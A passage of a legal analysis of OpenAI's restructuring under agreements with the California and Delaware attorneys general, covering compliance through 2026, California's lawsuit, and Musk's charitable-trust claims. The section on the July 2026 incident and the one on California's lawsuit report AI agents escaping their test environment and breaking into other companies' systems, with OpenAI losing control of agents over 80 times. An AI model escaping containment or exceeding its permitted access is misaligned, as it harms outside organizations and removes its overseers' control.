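California did not waive any claims over earlier conduct. Paragraph 23 preserves each side's rights in any other transaction or lawsuit, and paragraph 28 reserves all the attorney general's rights. Bonta or a successor could therefore still sue over the 2019 transfer of technology.

Members of the public almost certainly cannot enforce the memorandum. California lets outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties made it for the outsiders' benefit and meant to let them sue. The Foundation's directors acknowledge in paragraph 5 that they owe duties to its "public beneficiaries", but paragraph 23 limits the terms to the parties, and a judge would hesitate to give everyone a right that charity law denies them. A Foundation director who sued under section 5142 could use the memorandum as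 evidence of what the board had promised.

Whitmer contrasts California's memorandum, which both sides signed, with Delaware's statement, in which Jennings said she would not object as long as OpenAI did certain things. If OpenAI broke one of Delaware's conditions, Jennings could say that her reason for not objecting no longer held, and then sue under her ordinary powers over charities. It is less clear that she could ask a judge to enforce a condition simply because OpenAI had agreed to it. But Delaware's courts are the natural place to argue about the duties of a Delaware corporation's directors, so her office may need a contract less than California's does.

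### Whether the attorneys general got enough

Critics and defenders of the deal mostly judge it against different baselines. Not For Private Gain compared it with both OpenAI's previous structure and the one OpenAI first proposed.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Over all management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and can veto safety decisions |
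| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | On safety and security only |
| Special control over AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The warrant entitles the Foundation to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not said how many shares.

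Some critics object mainly to how much money the nonprofit gave up. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the value it lost to investors in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That figure depends on how likely OpenAI was to earn more than the caps. If it never did, the nonprofit gave up a worthless claim and received $130 billion. If AGI makes OpenAI the most valuable company in history, the nonprofit gave up most of the proceeds, and the warrant may make up for only part of the loss. Whitmer was somewhat reassured that Delaware had paid for its own financial advice, but outsiders cannot check the result without the warrant's terms. Not For Private Gain also points out that the warrant rewards the Foundation for fast growth, even though the Foundation is supposed to slow the company down if safety requires it.

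The more serious objection for the charity's purpose is that the Foundation will not use its control. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called that control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (*OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). The overlap between the boards strengthens this objection. The Foundation is supposed to replace OpenAI Group's directors if they put profit ahead of safety, but most of the people who would vote to do so are those same directors.

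One advantage of overlap is that directors who run the company know what it is building, while a separate board would depend on what executives chose to tell it. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the problem was also smaller than it looked, because the directors still owe a legal duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, and the attorneys general can enforce it. That is true, but it leaves enforcement to two state offices. Whitmer would have preferred that the boards share only about two directors, but the attorneys general accepted boards that share most of their directors.

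Defenders of the outcome can reply that OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control entirely, and with it most of the states' power over the business. Even Not For Private Gain called the final deal a substantial improvement. This shows that the attorneys general bargained well, but it doesn't establish that the deal was lawful. OpenAI had no right to its first plan, and a charity's directors have to justify a change by the charity's purpose, even if they first proposed something much worse.

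Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the business and had a special claim on AGI. It has now lost both. Microsoft's old license excluded AGI, but Microsoft can now use OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, through 2032. Whitmer called this a "poignant loss".

The attorneys general also had to consider that if they sued and lost, the states could end up with no conditions at all. A Delaware judge applying *Oberly* would have deferred to directors who said the mission needed capital, unless those directors had a personal stake in the deal. Some investors had stayed away, which supported OpenAI's claim, although Whitmer doubted that the old structure was holding it back much. The risk of losing makes the compromise on profit caps easier to understand than the one on overlapping boards, where OpenAI's need for capital gave it no obvious reason to resist.

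### If the Foundation decided to surrender control

The memorandum leaves the decision whether to give up the Class N stock "in the control of the NFP Board", meaning the Foundation's board. Nobody has tested what this allows. Suppose investors preparing for a stock market listing offer the Foundation $30 billion in ordinary shares if it returns its Class N stock, so that stockholders can elect the directors.

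On Wednesday, 6 January 2027, the Foundation's board votes for the deal in principle, but it cannot give final consent yet. A careful board would give notice to both states, because the surrender of the shares would change who controls OpenAI Group, and the company would almost certainly have to amend its charter to let stockholders elect directors. Paragraph 19 does not mention such a surrender by name, however, and the Foundation might argue that handing back its own property is not "consenting" to anything.

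The Foundation sends its notice to California at 6 p.m. on Friday, 8 January. Under paragraph 20, a notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts as filed on the next business day, so this one is filed on Monday, 11 January. The earliest date for final consent is therefore 1 February.

**Wednesday, 20 January.** California's attorney general has hired valuation experts, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. The experts find that the notice does not explain how the Foundation's bankers valued control. A notice that omits material facts does not count as filed, so the attorney general tells the Foundation that the 21 days have not begun. If the Foundation disagrees, the court in San Francisco can decide.

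On Thursday, 28 January, the Foundation supplies the valuation before 5 p.m. instead of contesting the request. The earliest date for consent moves to 18 February, which gives California 17 more days. California cannot keep delaying consent indefinitely, because the Foundation will eventually have disclosed everything material.

From late January to 17 February, California can accept the deal, bargain for better terms or sue. It has no veto, so to stop the deal it must persuade a judge to issue an injunction. It would argue that the surrender breaks the directors' duty to further the mission in paragraphs 5 and 6. OpenAI's lawyers would point to paragraph 2, which leaves the decision to the board. California would answer that directors must follow the charity's purpose in every decision they control, including this one.

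Delaware's attorney general receives her own 21 days' notice and could ask the Court of Chancery for an injunction. Her office would argue that the Foundation was giving up its main means of making AGI safe, and that this posed the "palpable and identifiable threat" to its purpose that *Oberly* describes. The Foundation would reply that another $30 billion for AI safety research and medicine also serves that purpose. Its reply would be much weaker if the directors who voted for the deal expected to gain from the listing, because they would then have to prove that the deal was fair.

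Both offices would look closely at the minutes, because a judge would be more likely to defer to directors who had discussed what the Foundation could still do about an unsafe model after the surrender.

On Thursday, 18 February, no judge has intervened, so the Foundation consents. OpenAI Group files its amended charter, and the Class N stock ceases to exist.

The memorandum would remain in force, because California never agreed to end it, but much of it would have no effect. The Foundation's powers in paragraphs 2 and 7 last only while it holds Class N stock. OpenAI Group's new board and stockholders could remove the safety rule from the certificate, because the Foundation would no longer have the right to approve changes. The safety committee could still rely on its contract with OpenAI Group, unless the Foundation had traded that away too, but the Foundation would have to sue the company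 to enforce the contract because it could no longer replace the directors.

Either attorney general could still sue after the surrender. But by then people might have bought shares in the listing without knowing of any breach, and a court would be reluctant to take away voting rights they had paid for. A state that wanted to stop the surrender would have to go to court before 18 February.

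## How the conditions have been enforced since October 2025

By early December 2026, the two states' conditions had applied for just over 13 months. OpenAI had appointed the extra Foundation-only director it promised. California had sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over safety, but under laws that apply to any business rather than under charity law.

### What outsiders can check

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 conditions. It judged that OpenAI was meeting five and "presumed" it was meeting another eight, usually because there was no public evidence of a breach. It suspected OpenAI of breaching three, which cover safety decisions, the Foundation's resources and the independence of OpenAI Group's directors. It rated one of the remaining four as partly met and the other three as uncertain or not yet due.

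Four of the five conditions it could confirm are formal: OpenAI is still headquartered in San Francisco, the Foundation still holds its Class N stock, the mission has not changed, and the Charter is still on OpenAI's website. Most of the conditions about conduct concern things that happen in private.

| Condition | Known by December 2026 | Can the public check? |
|---|---|---|
| Second Foundation-only director | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 | Yes |
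| Committee's power over releases | Two formal requests for delay | Only through court testimony |
| Free staff and resources for the Foundation | No known staff for safety oversight | No, the contract is private |
| Annual public report | None by September, and apparently none since | Yes |
| Meetings with attorneys general | Nothing about dates or content | No |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | No known event that required it | Not the notice itself |

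### The second Foundation-only director

The two directors whom OpenAI added in July 2026 sit on both boards, so their appointment did not help meet the condition. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board only. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and he advises the US government on AI standards. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will observe OpenAI Group's board without a vote and join the Safety and Security Committee.

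The wording of the condition is open to some argument. Paragraph 14 of the California Attorney General's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was not a director when the parties signed the memorandum, so on a strict reading, OpenAI had to take one of the seven overlapping directors off OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI could answer that "current" means in office at the deadline. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a website where critics graded OpenAI's first year under the memorandum, accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

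Following the strict reading would have reduced the overlap between the boards, but OpenAI enlarged the Foundation's board instead. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors were due to sit on both boards at closing, and nine of 11 do now. The share of directors on both boards has fallen only from 88 to 82 percent, and two more people have duties to both organizations.

Christiano may still matter more than these numbers indicate. If all four people who were on the Safety and Security Committee in November 2025 are still members, he is its second member without a seat on OpenAI Group's board. He has also been openly critical of the industry. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reported his warning that AI companies, including OpenAI, are not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. As a Foundation director, he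 may be able to sue over a breach of the charitable purpose.

The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. This inference is weak because OpenAI had to name someone by late October anyway.

### What the safety committee is known to have done

According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified at the Musk trial that, besides the two formal requests for delay, the committee's requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The coalition found this encouraging but noted that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. There is no public evidence that the committee has ever refused a release.

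The public has this testimony only because Musk sued. None of the conditions requires OpenAI to announce that the committee has delayed a model.

The committee's members are part-time directors, so they rely heavily on what others tell them. The Foundation hired its first full-time staff in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and in September it still had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain found no sign that any of the Foundation's staff worked on overseeing OpenAI Group. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

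The coalition treats this as a possible breach of paragraph 13, which requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation staff and resources without charge. A breach would be hard to prove because OpenAI Group only has to supply what the Foundation "reasonably requires". If the Foundation's directors never asked for safety staff, OpenAI Group has not broken its promise. The directors would then be at fault for failing to equip themselves to oversee the company.

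The Foundation's grants are much easier to follow, because charities have to report them on their tax returns. According to a summary by IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, of a *New York Times* report on the latest return, the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. In the eight months to December 2026 it approved another $1 billion in commitments, of which it had paid out several hundred million.

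### The July 2026 incident as a test of the safety rule

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs.

The coalition argued that the incident calls into question whether OpenAI is following paragraph 8, the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. A court would need more evidence than the incident itself, because paragraph 8 governs what OpenAI Group's directors and the committee's members consider in their decisions. By the coalition's own account, OpenAI's employees made many of the decisions about running and supervising the tests. Bad supervision by employees does not prove that a director weighed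 profit against safety. Board minutes might prove it, and an attorney general could demand them.

OpenAI also had not updated its written policies to match the conditions. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025 and did not reflect the committee's power to stop a release. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would update the framework, and it kept some training and testing on hold until they met stricter security standards.

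On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The states' conditions do not require this, but the assessments could help the committee a good deal if the findings reach it and not just OpenAI's management.

### Reports, meetings and notices

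Paragraph 17 requires OpenAI Group to report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain knew of no such report in September, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one by early December. If it has not, this is probably the clearest lapse so far, because the first year ended on 28 October. OpenAI could reply that paragraph 17 sets no date and that a report late in 2026 would satisfy it.

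A delay of a few weeks does little harm in itself. But the report and the Charter are the only documents the conditions require OpenAI to publish, and the Charter doesn't cover the past year. The coalition had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what it counts as a safety and security issue, what the committee did before the July incident, and how directors handle their duties to two boards.

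The meetings with the attorneys general are private. In paragraph 18 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI also promises to give the office "timely information about its operations" in connection with these meetings. That promise matters more now that California has accused OpenAI of withholding information.

Not For Private Gain identified no event by September that would have required the 21-day notice and reported that OpenAI Group had not amended its charter.

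### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Companies usually rewrite their charters before going public, and depending on its terms, a rewrite could require the 21-day notice or the Foundation's written approval. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive the listing.

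The public could also learn more from the listing than it has from the conditions. US securities law requires a company going public to disclose who controls it and to file its important contracts. The prospectus should therefore describe the Class N stock in detail and may include the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

OpenAI's critics see the listing as a chance to get better terms. In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit the memorandum before the listing. The Economic Security Project, which belongs to the coalition, issued a press release in which Teri Olle called the unresolved questions a "potential liability" for investors. Bonta cannot rewrite the memorandum alone, but OpenAI has good reason to avoid a new case under charity law when it is about to sell shares to the public.

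OpenAI has reportedly suggested that AI companies each give the federal government a 5 percent stake. It has not said whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones, which could include the Foundation's. If the Foundation gave up shares and other investors did not, the charity would be paying for a deal that mainly helped the company, and its directors would have to explain how that served the mission.

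### The critics' report card and OpenAI's account

The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Its best evidence concerns the business interests of OpenAI's leaders, and much of that evidence became public through Musk's case. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman also has a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI.

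The report card calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The facts it lists justify an investigation, but they don't show that the contracts were unlawful. Whether they were would depend on who approved them and on what terms.

Some of the report card's other criticisms are weaker. It claims that OpenAI removed safety from its mission, but OpenAI made that change in a tax return, not in its certificate of incorporation. It counts four safety teams as closed since the restructuring, but OpenAI disbanded one of them, the Superalignment team, in May 2024. It also treats the memorandum as requiring a properly staffed safety committee, which is more than paragraph 13 promises.

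The OpenAI Foundation describes the year more favorably. When it announced Christiano's appointment, it said that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" made its governance stronger, and it credited the two attorneys general with helping to strengthen it. Neither account shows whether nine directors who also run the business will overrule it when safety is expensive. Kolter's two requests for delay are some evidence that the committee will, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much those delays cost.

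### California's investigation and lawsuit

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. That same month, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company, and New York had demanded records on advertising, user data and the treatment of minors (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). After the July incident, 15 states called for more transparency (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

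Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident in September. At the end of that month his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The state blames a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. According to the state, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint also alleges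 that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

California wants the court to impose civil penalties on OpenAI and order it to end the danger. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the state was also seeking damages, but the complaint's title does not list them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. Anthropic and Meta have reported that their models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Those reports may help OpenAI argue about which precautions were normal at the time, but they do not rebut the claims that OpenAI misled the public and withheld information.

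OpenAI does not appear to have filed an answer by early December, which is unsurprising because California defendants normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint.

### Why California's choice of law matters

The complaint's caption cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a large number of people. The California Attorney General introduces the case in the first nine paragraphs without mentioning the Foundation's charitable purpose or the memorandum. There, the Attorney General holds OpenAI to the duty to act safely and lawfully that applies to "any business".

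The state named the Foundation as a defendant, but that does not make this a charity case. The Florida Attorney General also named the Foundation, in a suit under consumer protection law and the common law.

These laws let California avoid several difficulties of a charity case. The state can compare what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards with what OpenAI did, without having to define what benefits humanity. The business judgment rule is no obstacle, because it protects directors' decisions, not a company's misleading statements. California can also sue OpenAI Group directly, even though the company is not a party to the memorandum. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which could add up to a large sum if the court counts each misleading statement or affected customer separately.

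The nuisance claim is riskier because OpenAI can argue that a break-in harms the company that suffers it, not the community at large. California argues that a future loss of control could affect almost anything connected to the internet. The California Attorney General argued in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

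Even if California won on both grounds, the Foundation's board would stay as it is. The court would not need to decide whether the directors supervised the company properly, whether their business interests influenced them, or whether the Foundation received enough in the restructuring. In a charity case, a court can order wrongdoers to repay the charity, but civil penalties go to the government. Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable assets, and a penalty against OpenAI Group would reduce the value of the Foundation's stake.

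California can still bring charity claims after suing this way. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws, so the state could try to bring OpenAI's charitable duties into this case. It could also file a separate case, which it generally has ten years to do.

The state's allegations are close to those needed for a claim under the memorandum. If directors took part in a decision to put growth ahead of safety, they broke the rule in paragraph 8. If OpenAI withheld information about its operations, it may have broken its promise in paragraph 18. The same San Francisco court hears disputes under the memorandum.

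Explaining why he sued, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He does not seem to have explained why he chose the laws he sued under, so any account of that choice is inference. The most likely reason is that these claims are easier to prove, especially for an office that says it has not received the records it asked for. Different teams may also have handled the two matters, since one senior lawyer signed the memorandum and another is listed first on the complaint. Bonta may also have wanted to avoid a charity case because it would raise the question of whether he settled for too little in 2025.

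### Delaware since the restructuring

Delaware is not a party to California's lawsuit. Jennings could use her own rights to meetings and advance notice without the public knowing, so a lack of announcements from her office would be weak evidence that it has been inactive.

In April 2026, OpenAI urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk, seven months before one of them sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) describes the letter, in which OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, accused Musk of trying to take control of the nonprofit for personal gain. The request fitted OpenAI's view that the attorneys general, rather than a rival who once gave the charity money, should protect it.

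Jennings could also act if OpenAI has missed one of her conditions, and a missing annual report would give her a simple reason to ask questions. California's complaint does not cover the duties of the Foundation's directors, which come from Delaware law. She could ask the Court of Chancery to examine what the directors knew before July 2026, regardless of the outcome of California's case.

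## Musk's lawsuit: whether a donor can enforce the purpose

Neither attorney general has sued OpenAI for breaching its charitable purpose, but Elon Musk has. He had to sue as a donor, because he had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and nobody had authorized him to act for the public. American courts have traditionally refused to hear such suits from donors, reasoning that they no longer have a stake in a charity once they have given it money. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who heard the case, nevertheless let Musk take his claim to trial.

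### The 26 claims

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that case in June, the day before a hearing on the defendants' request to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court in August. In an October 2025 motion, OpenAI counted 26 claims that Musk and his company xAI had brought against it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. The judge split the claims into two phases, starting with those about OpenAI's founding promises.

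| Claim against OpenAI | What Musk had to show | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| Express contract | A definite agreement in words | Dismissed it |
| Implied contract | An agreement that conduct reveals | Let it proceed, but Musk dropped it |
| Self-dealing and breach of duty to OpenAI | Misconduct by directors, and a right to sue over it | Dismissed both |
| Racketeering | A pattern of crimes | Dismissed it |
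| Fraud | A knowingly false promise on which he relied | Sent it to trial |
| Constructive fraud | A breach of a special duty to him, on which he relied | Sent it to trial |
| Unjust enrichment | A benefit that OpenAI unfairly kept at his expense | Sent it to trial |
| Breach of charitable trust | Misuse of property given in trust for a charitable purpose | Sent it to trial |
| Antitrust and related claims | Unfair harm to competition | Left them for the second phase |

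About half of the 26 claims failed before the two sides exchanged evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes the judge's ruling on the contract claims. Both sides agreed that no single document set out a contract, and she held that emails from 2015 to 2019 did not form one. But she let Musk argue that the parties' conduct implied a contract. In October 2025 she made him choose between that claim and unjust enrichment, and he chose unjust enrichment.

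The loss of the self-dealing claim mattered more for the charity. According to *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail in his attempt to block OpenAI's for-profit conversion* (Meyer, 2025), Gonzalez Rogers rejected the claim because neither Musk nor his co-plaintiff at the time, former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis, was still involved with OpenAI. Musk therefore could not argue that the directors had broken their duties to the charity. He could complain only about what they had told him and how they had used his money.

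Of the four claims that went to trial, only the charitable trust claim concerned a duty to a public purpose. The constructive fraud claim depended on it, because the special duty that OpenAI allegedly owed Musk came from the trust. Any backer misled by a startup could bring the other two claims, fraud and unjust enrichment.

Microsoft also remained a defendant. Musk accused it of helping OpenAI's leaders breach their duties, and he had to prove that it actually knew of the breach. In a March 2018 email, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans, and said he could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could infer knowledge from this and other internal messages. She threw out Musk's two other claims against Microsoft,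 including one for unjust enrichment, because he had shown no benefit that Microsoft had received directly from him.

### The March 2025 ruling

Musk had asked the judge to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company until the trial. To get such an injunction, a plaintiff normally has to show that they are likely to win the case, that they would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, that denying the injunction would hurt them more than granting it would hurt the defendant, and that the injunction would benefit the public.

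In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion because she could not say that Musk would probably win. She called it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. The founders' emails were "highly suggestive", but there was also evidence that Musk had considered making OpenAI a for-profit himself, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

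Her view of the other three factors depended on whether a trust existed. If it did, preventing a breach would serve the public, and the balance of hardships "would certainly tip" toward Musk, since Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that using "the public's money" to fund a nonprofit's conversion does irreparable harm, a passage that Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) called a curveball. She offered Musk a quick trial on the trust claim that fall, but it did not take place until 2026.

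Commentators disagreed about how much Gonzalez Rogers had conceded. Garrison Lovely, in *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*, read her as saying that the injunction would have been justified if Musk had clearly had standing. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, argued that standing was not the obstacle. Its author is not a lawyer, but the ruling supports the post. Gonzalez Rogers found in a footnote that Musk's standing was sufficient for the time being because he had created the alleged trust, but she doubted whether the trust existed.

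On Lovely's reading, the attorneys general could have brought Musk's claim themselves and won, since nobody doubts their standing. On the narrower reading, they would have had to prove a case of their own, but they could have relied on the purpose in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation instead of Musk's emails.

Even without an injunction, the ruling put pressure on OpenAI. Michael Dorff, who heads a business law institute at UCLA, called the pending trial "a pretty big impediment" to the conversion. According to Meyer, directors who went ahead risked personal liability if a court later found the conversion illegal. Two months later, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but the attorneys general were also pressing it, so it is hard to tell how much Musk's case contributed.

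### A general gift or a gift with terms

A charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose and an intention to create the trust. Musk had clearly provided property. His $38 million included quarterly payments of $5 million until 2017 and $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent, which he paid until September 2020. He also counted his time, advice and reputation, and some Tesla cars, as contributions. OpenAI answered that nobody can hold skill or labor in trust, and that the cars had gone to four employees Musk had picked.

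The harder issue was what Musk had intended the money for. Under section 28 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a gift to a charity creates a trust only if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. Musk testified that he gave on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit, but no gift agreement recorded either term.

OpenAI offered evidence that Musk's gifts were general. Its tax returns and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts, and Musk had access to them and had not objected. The Internal Revenue Service treats a gift as restricted by the donor only if the donor limits its use more specifically than the charity's own articles or bylaws do. According to OpenAI, the only restrictions that Musk's lawyers could name were commitments it had already made to the public in its certificate, Charter and other public documents.

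A charity must use even an unrestricted gift for the purposes in its charter, according to *Derblom v. Archdiocese of Hartford*, a 2023 decision of Connecticut's highest court that OpenAI cited. If that duty were enough to create a trust, almost any donor could claim to have created one.

In her January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, Gonzalez Rogers found no case law requiring a donor's terms to go beyond the charity's existing mission. She pointed out that a gift to a hospital or university for medical research creates a trust, even though medical research is already part of what a research hospital does. Whether Musk had attached his two terms was a disputed fact that a trial would have to settle.

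Her comparison works better for open source than for nonprofit status. A research hospital also treats patients and trains doctors, so a donor who specifies research rules out many ways to spend the money. A donor who tells a charity to remain a nonprofit rules out much less, because the law already forbids charities from having owners. A donor could restrict the money further by requiring open source, because the 2015 certificate made only a qualified promise of it.

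"Remain a nonprofit" is also ambiguous. The charity Musk funded was still a nonprofit after 2019, but he complained that it had moved its staff and technology into a company with investors. To win on this term, he needed to show that he had required the work itself to stay in the nonprofit. His best evidence was an early understanding among the founders that the technology "would be owned by the foundation".

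Musk also argued that the rule on general gifts applies only to public donors, not to a charity's founders. The judge called this "novel, and unsupported" and did not rule on it. *Oberly v. Kirby* counts against the argument, because the Delaware court treated a founder's gift to a charitable corporation as an outright gift for the corporation's purposes.

### What the founders wrote in 2017

In September 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more money, Musk emailed the others that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman sent similar assurances through Zilis.

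This exchange comes close to setting a term, because Musk made further money depend on an answer and got a reassuring one. But it came after Musk had, according to OpenAI, halted his large payments that August. A donor can set terms for future gifts, but cannot normally add them to money a charity already has. So the emails are direct evidence only about what Musk gave afterwards, which was mostly office rent, including just under $10 million after he left the board. For the earlier gifts, they show at most what the founders may have understood all along.

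The rent creates another problem for Musk. If he gave money for an office and OpenAI spent it on the office, it is hard to say that OpenAI misused the money. He would have to argue that he paid for the office only on condition that a nonprofit, open-source lab occupied it.

Brockman's private notes, which OpenAI had to hand over in the case, hurt OpenAI's reputation more than they help Musk prove a trust. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". The note matters a good deal to the fraud claim, which depends on whether Brockman meant what he told Musk. But a trust depends on what the donor made known when he gave the money, so another person's private doubts cannot create one.

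In one note that bears on Musk's terms, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it to a b-corp without him. He evidently thought Musk had some moral claim over OpenAI's form. But "without him" suggests the wrong lay at least partly in excluding Musk, not simply in seeking profit.

OpenAI could also point to Musk's own conduct. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, as its "cash cow". A donor willing to put the lab under a listed company would struggle to persuade a jury that he had required it to remain a nonprofit. But the judge's order records that Musk insisted throughout these talks that OpenAI should remain a "philanthropic endeavor". The defense was still arguing at trial that his gifts were not specific enough to create a trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

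### Whether California lets a donor sue

Even if Musk had created a trust, he might not have been able to enforce it. The old common-law rule, reproduced in CALI's casebook, barred donors from suing to enforce a completed charitable gift, whether they gave it outright or in trust. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts (1959) kept that rule and expressly listed the settlor, the person who creates a trust, among those who could not sue.

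Section 94 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2012, reversed that rule for settlors. According to comment g, an explanatory note to that section, the change departs from traditional doctrine but is justified by society's interest in honoring donors' reasonable expectations and in better enforcement of charitable trusts.

OpenAI argued that no California court had accepted the change, and that a federal court deciding a question of state law must apply that law as it stands. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the California Supreme Court had made the Second Restatement part of state law in *Holt*, the 1964 case about the osteopathic college, and that California courts now treat the Third Restatement as its updated version.

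Her answer is reasonable, but the cases she cited for it are not very strong. The court in the 2022 Narcotics Anonymous decision did use section 94, but the plaintiff had not created the trust, so the court did not need to decide what a settlor may do. In *Carne v. Worthington* (2016), the court said only that courts may look to the Third Restatement for guidance. The version of the Restatement that the court adopted in *Holt* takes the opposite position on this point. She has better support in California's Probate Code, which adopts the common law of trusts as courts continue to develop it.

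**An interest in the property.** One sentence in *Holt* seems to exclude Musk, because it limits objections to a trustee, a beneficiary, or someone with a reversionary interest, meaning a right to get the property back. Musk had told the court that he claimed no such right. Gonzalez Rogers relied on a different passage, in which Justice Traynor recognized that donors who direct their gifts to particular charitable purposes also have an interest. The plaintiffs in *Holt* were trustees, and she acknowledged that the passage on donors was dicta, a remark the court did not need for its decision.

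She found stronger support in a later case about a donor. In July 2000 the L.B. Research and Education Foundation gave $1 million to endow a professorship of heart surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The signed agreement required the professor to be a trained cardiac surgeon with a strong record in basic research. If UCLA broke the terms, the money would go to the university's San Francisco medical school. The foundation sued in 2003, alleging that UCLA had given the post to an unqualified person despite objections from the foundation and California's attorney general. UCLA replied that only the attorney general could bring such a case.

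In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, the California Court of Appeal sided with the donor. Vogel (2005) wrote that even if the gift had created a charitable trust, the attorney general's power would not "in this type of case" prevent the donor from enforcing it. Gonzalez Rogers treated this as authority for Musk's right to sue. *A Charitable Catch-22* said the case appeared to begin a move toward donor standing in California.

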